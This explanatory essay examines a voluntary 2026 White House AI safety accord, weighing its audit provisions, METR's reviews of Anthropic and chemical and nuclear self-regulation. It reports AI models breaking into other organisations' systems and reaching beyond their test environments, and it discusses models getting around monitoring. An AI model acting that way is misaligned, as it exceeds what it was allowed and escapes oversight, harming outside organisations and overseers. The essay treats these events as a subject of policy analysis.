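The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a two-page set of voluntary promises that President Donald Trump and executives of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed, among other things, to have outsiders assess their safety controls. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, not only systems that outperform people.

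The accord followed the same kind of break-ins that led the European Commission to question OpenAI and Anthropic. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments.

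### What the companies promised

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the accord's text, which describes "four layers of controls and audits". Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and after release, with particular attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also promises to make sure that its models do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work and that any problems are fixed. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the same controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company acts on them. Commitment 8 of the European code divides responsibility similarly.

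Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 pledges but not the 2026 accord.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", which in practice means that no court or agency can punish a company for breaking it. House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a statement of voluntary commitments that "sets forth expectations" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Consumer-protection authorities can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception, but the accord's promises are so loosely worded that a company could usually argue it had kept them.

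The accord itself contained no dates. On 3 December the White House published some after its AI task force met the six companies. The task force had adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines:

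| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up the internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to convene the independent board committee for a compliance review |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will also hire them a month before they have to set the minimum standards. An auditor who signs a contract in December may therefore not know what it will be checking, and the company can write the standards after it has chosen its auditor.

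### What the accord leaves open

The companies did not agree on any qualifications for an "auditor or evaluator", so the phrase could cover a large accounting firm, a university laboratory or a new start-up. They also did not define "independent", so an auditor might have helped to design the controls it examines or might sell other services to the same company. Each company chooses its auditor and presumably pays it, which gives the auditor the same reason to be lenient as auditors who issue SOC 2 reports.

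Auditors assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. For example, a developer's monitoring software might raise 10,000 alerts a day about its AI agents, while company policy requires staff to read 100 of them. If staff read 100 every day, an auditor can report that the control is operating as intended, although nobody reads the other 9,900. A developer that aims to read every alert but reads only 9,000 would fail the same test.

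The companies also did not promise to publish anything the auditors find. The accord is supposed to give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but they may see only an announcement that an audit took place.

The accord gives nobody outside a company the power to stop a release. An auditor can report a problem to the board committee, which must ensure that the company fixes it, but the company did not promise to hold the model back until then. The committee's independence may also be limited. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so directors who blocked an important model could lose their seats.

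### What the auditors want

Avani Desai runs Schellman, the firm that certified Amazon's Bedrock service and was the first auditor for AIUC-1. In the Fortune article *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, Desai (2026) argues that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. Desai proposes minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and an independent check on the assessors' work. Reports should also explain which risks the assessor left out, because customers might otherwise mistake a narrow finding for an endorsement of the whole system.

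Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another certifier, makes a similar case in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026). He adds that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

Both firms sell this kind of work and would probably gain from the rules they want. If the White House required accreditation, for instance, Schellman and A-LIGN could compete for the contracts, but a small group of machine-learning researchers might not be able to. Those researchers may be better at finding out whether a model can get around its monitoring. Desai accepts that auditors and technical evaluators have different skills and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. The gaps Desai describes are real, even if the firms would profit from filling them.

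### The case for a voluntary accord

*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, a policy the vice president praised on the day of the signing. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* quotes Amodei as saying that by working with the president "we can win safely". Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended.

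The best argument for the accord is speed. The companies signed it ten weeks after OpenAI acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face break-in, and should have auditors by the end of the year. Europe's first harmonised standard for high-risk AI took almost three and a half years to gain legal effect. A detailed law written in 2023 would also have contained little about agents that escape from tests, whereas the signatories have agreed to meet regularly and update their safety standards as models improve.

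But companies can weaken a voluntary standard as quickly as they can strengthen it, as Google did with its AI Principles and Anthropic did with its promise to pause. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The public may want more than self-policing. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from mid-September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

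### What METR could establish at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, published two reviews of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. They are a good guide to what a capable outsider can find out with the company's cooperation, though they were not audits under the accord.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the first review, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, and put in about as much time as two and a half full-time employees, or nearly 140 working days on one question. By comparison, an ISO/IEC 42001 audit of a 100-person AI company takes 12 days, though Anthropic is much larger. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers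 and the use of AI. It accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main evidence was an index that combines results from many tests into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

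METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On the simplest reading, without AI's help Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast.

This uncertainty matters because Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress also depends on a doubling. METR spent eleven weeks inside the company and still could not say with confidence whether progress had doubled. An auditor under the accord who had to answer such a question yes or no would be claiming more than the evidence could support.

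The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered part of a report that Anthropic published in August. METR also saw a private version. It agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought that the August report understated the acceleration and that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

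Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met. Given the timing, METR's criticism may have influenced the decision, although Anthropic attributed the decision to its expectations for future models. If METR was right about July, the warning came almost four months late.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from both reviews. In the first, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

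METR had negotiated some protection. It could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It could also publish its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic's reason is plausible. If its researchers have found a way to make AI research much faster, publishing the method could speed up the race that worries METR. But other researchers cannot check METR's reasoning, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points where a second opinion would be most useful.

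Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the review nonetheless persuaded many readers to expect powerful AI sooner. One finding Mowshowitz lists is that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

A government body or a second evaluator could see the unredacted evidence and keep it confidential, as the European AI Office does with the safety reports it receives. The companies did not promise in the accord to show the evidence to either.

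METR also has an incentive problem, although a smaller one than a commercial auditor's. It needs Anthropic's permission to come back, but it does not depend on the company for fees. In this case it still criticised Anthropic's risk report in public.

### Grading an audit by its access

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, from which a reader could tell how much an auditor had seen of a company such as OpenAI or Meta. Several members of the group work at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes such audits. The group recommends the lowest level as a starting point for all leading developers, and says the most advanced should soon reach the second, which requires more access to non-public information. At the highest level, auditors would verify a company's claims continuously.

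For example, an auditor might want to know how often a company's agents have tried to break out of their test environments. With little access, the auditor might read the company's own summary. With more access, the auditor could search the original logs and interview the engineers who investigated. To rule out deception, the auditor would also need to know that nobody had deleted log entries, which might require recording equipment that the company cannot alter.

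METR's work at Anthropic went well beyond a company-written summary. But METR examined one subject for a limited time and relied largely on data Anthropic supplied, so it could not have ruled out a determined attempt to mislead it.

The grades would fit the accord well because a company could announce which level its auditor had reached, and customers could compare that level with its rivals' levels. However, a deep audit can still use a weak criterion. In the earlier example, an auditor with complete access to the monitoring software would still approve a policy of reading 100 of 10,000 alerts.

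### Can competitors police each other?

Trump said of the signatories, "They're really going to be policing each other." Chemical companies and nuclear power operators have both tried something similar, with very different results.

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later, the American chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care, whose members promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealing with the public. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared members with non-members, using data on toxic emissions from about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. Heavier polluters had also been more likely to join. During those years the programme had no independent inspections, and the association did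 not expel members for ignoring the codes.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) also found that plants belonging to Responsible Care members released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants. But their companion study found that the programme reduced accidents by more than two-thirds. One likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while everyday pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

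AI companies may follow the same pattern. A model that hacks another company brings bad publicity and questions from governments, so developers have good reason to prevent it. They have less reason to worry about harm that nobody traces back to them, such as slightly bad advice to millions of users.

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors, who include engineers on loan from other operators, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO shares the grades with the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the others. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance costs.

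A typical reactor had about seven emergency shutdowns in 1980 and about one in 1990. INPO usually gets some of the credit, although government regulation became stricter over the same period and there was no comparison group. Both INPO and the government's inspectors missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel.

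| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Members assessed themselves | INPO staff and engineers from other operators | An auditor chosen by each company |
| Sanctions | None in practice | Pressure from other chief executives and higher insurance costs | None |
| Regulator | Enforced pollution laws but not the codes | Can shut down a plant | No federal regulator can stop a release |

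INPO's peer pressure depended on the regulator's power to shut plants. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the company could not reopen it without the government's approval. INPO then told the owner's board that its senior managers were to blame, and the company's leaders soon left.

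INPO keeps its grades confidential, which encourages plant staff to speak openly about mistakes. Supporters of the accord can fairly cite this in reply to people who want every AI audit published in full. But INPO also sends its own inspectors to every plant and grades all plants using the same system. If six AI companies each had a different auditor and their own internal standards, they would find it hard to tell which of them was the worst.

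The nuclear operators also had less to lose by helping each other. In the 1980s most of them were regional monopolies, so a power company in Ohio could explain a safety improvement to one in Georgia without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, and Anthropic redacted METR's review to keep information from its rivals. Developers may be reluctant to let one another's engineers inspect their systems, so an INPO for AI would probably need its own permanent staff.

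### Turning the accord into law

A law could create the regulator that the accord lacks. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but they set no date. Trump told reporters he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety but did not say what powers it would have, according to The Straits Times. Democrats won control of Congress in November, which may help supporters of stricter rules, but Trump has resisted new safety rules and would normally still have to sign any bill.

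If Congress copied the accord into law as it stands, companies would have to hire an auditor of their choice to check standards they wrote themselves, and they could comply with a weak audit. If the same law overrode state rules on AI, as the Trump administration has wanted, it could leave the public with less protection than it has now, because California already requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A stronger law would define who may audit, give a public body the full reports and let that body delay a release.
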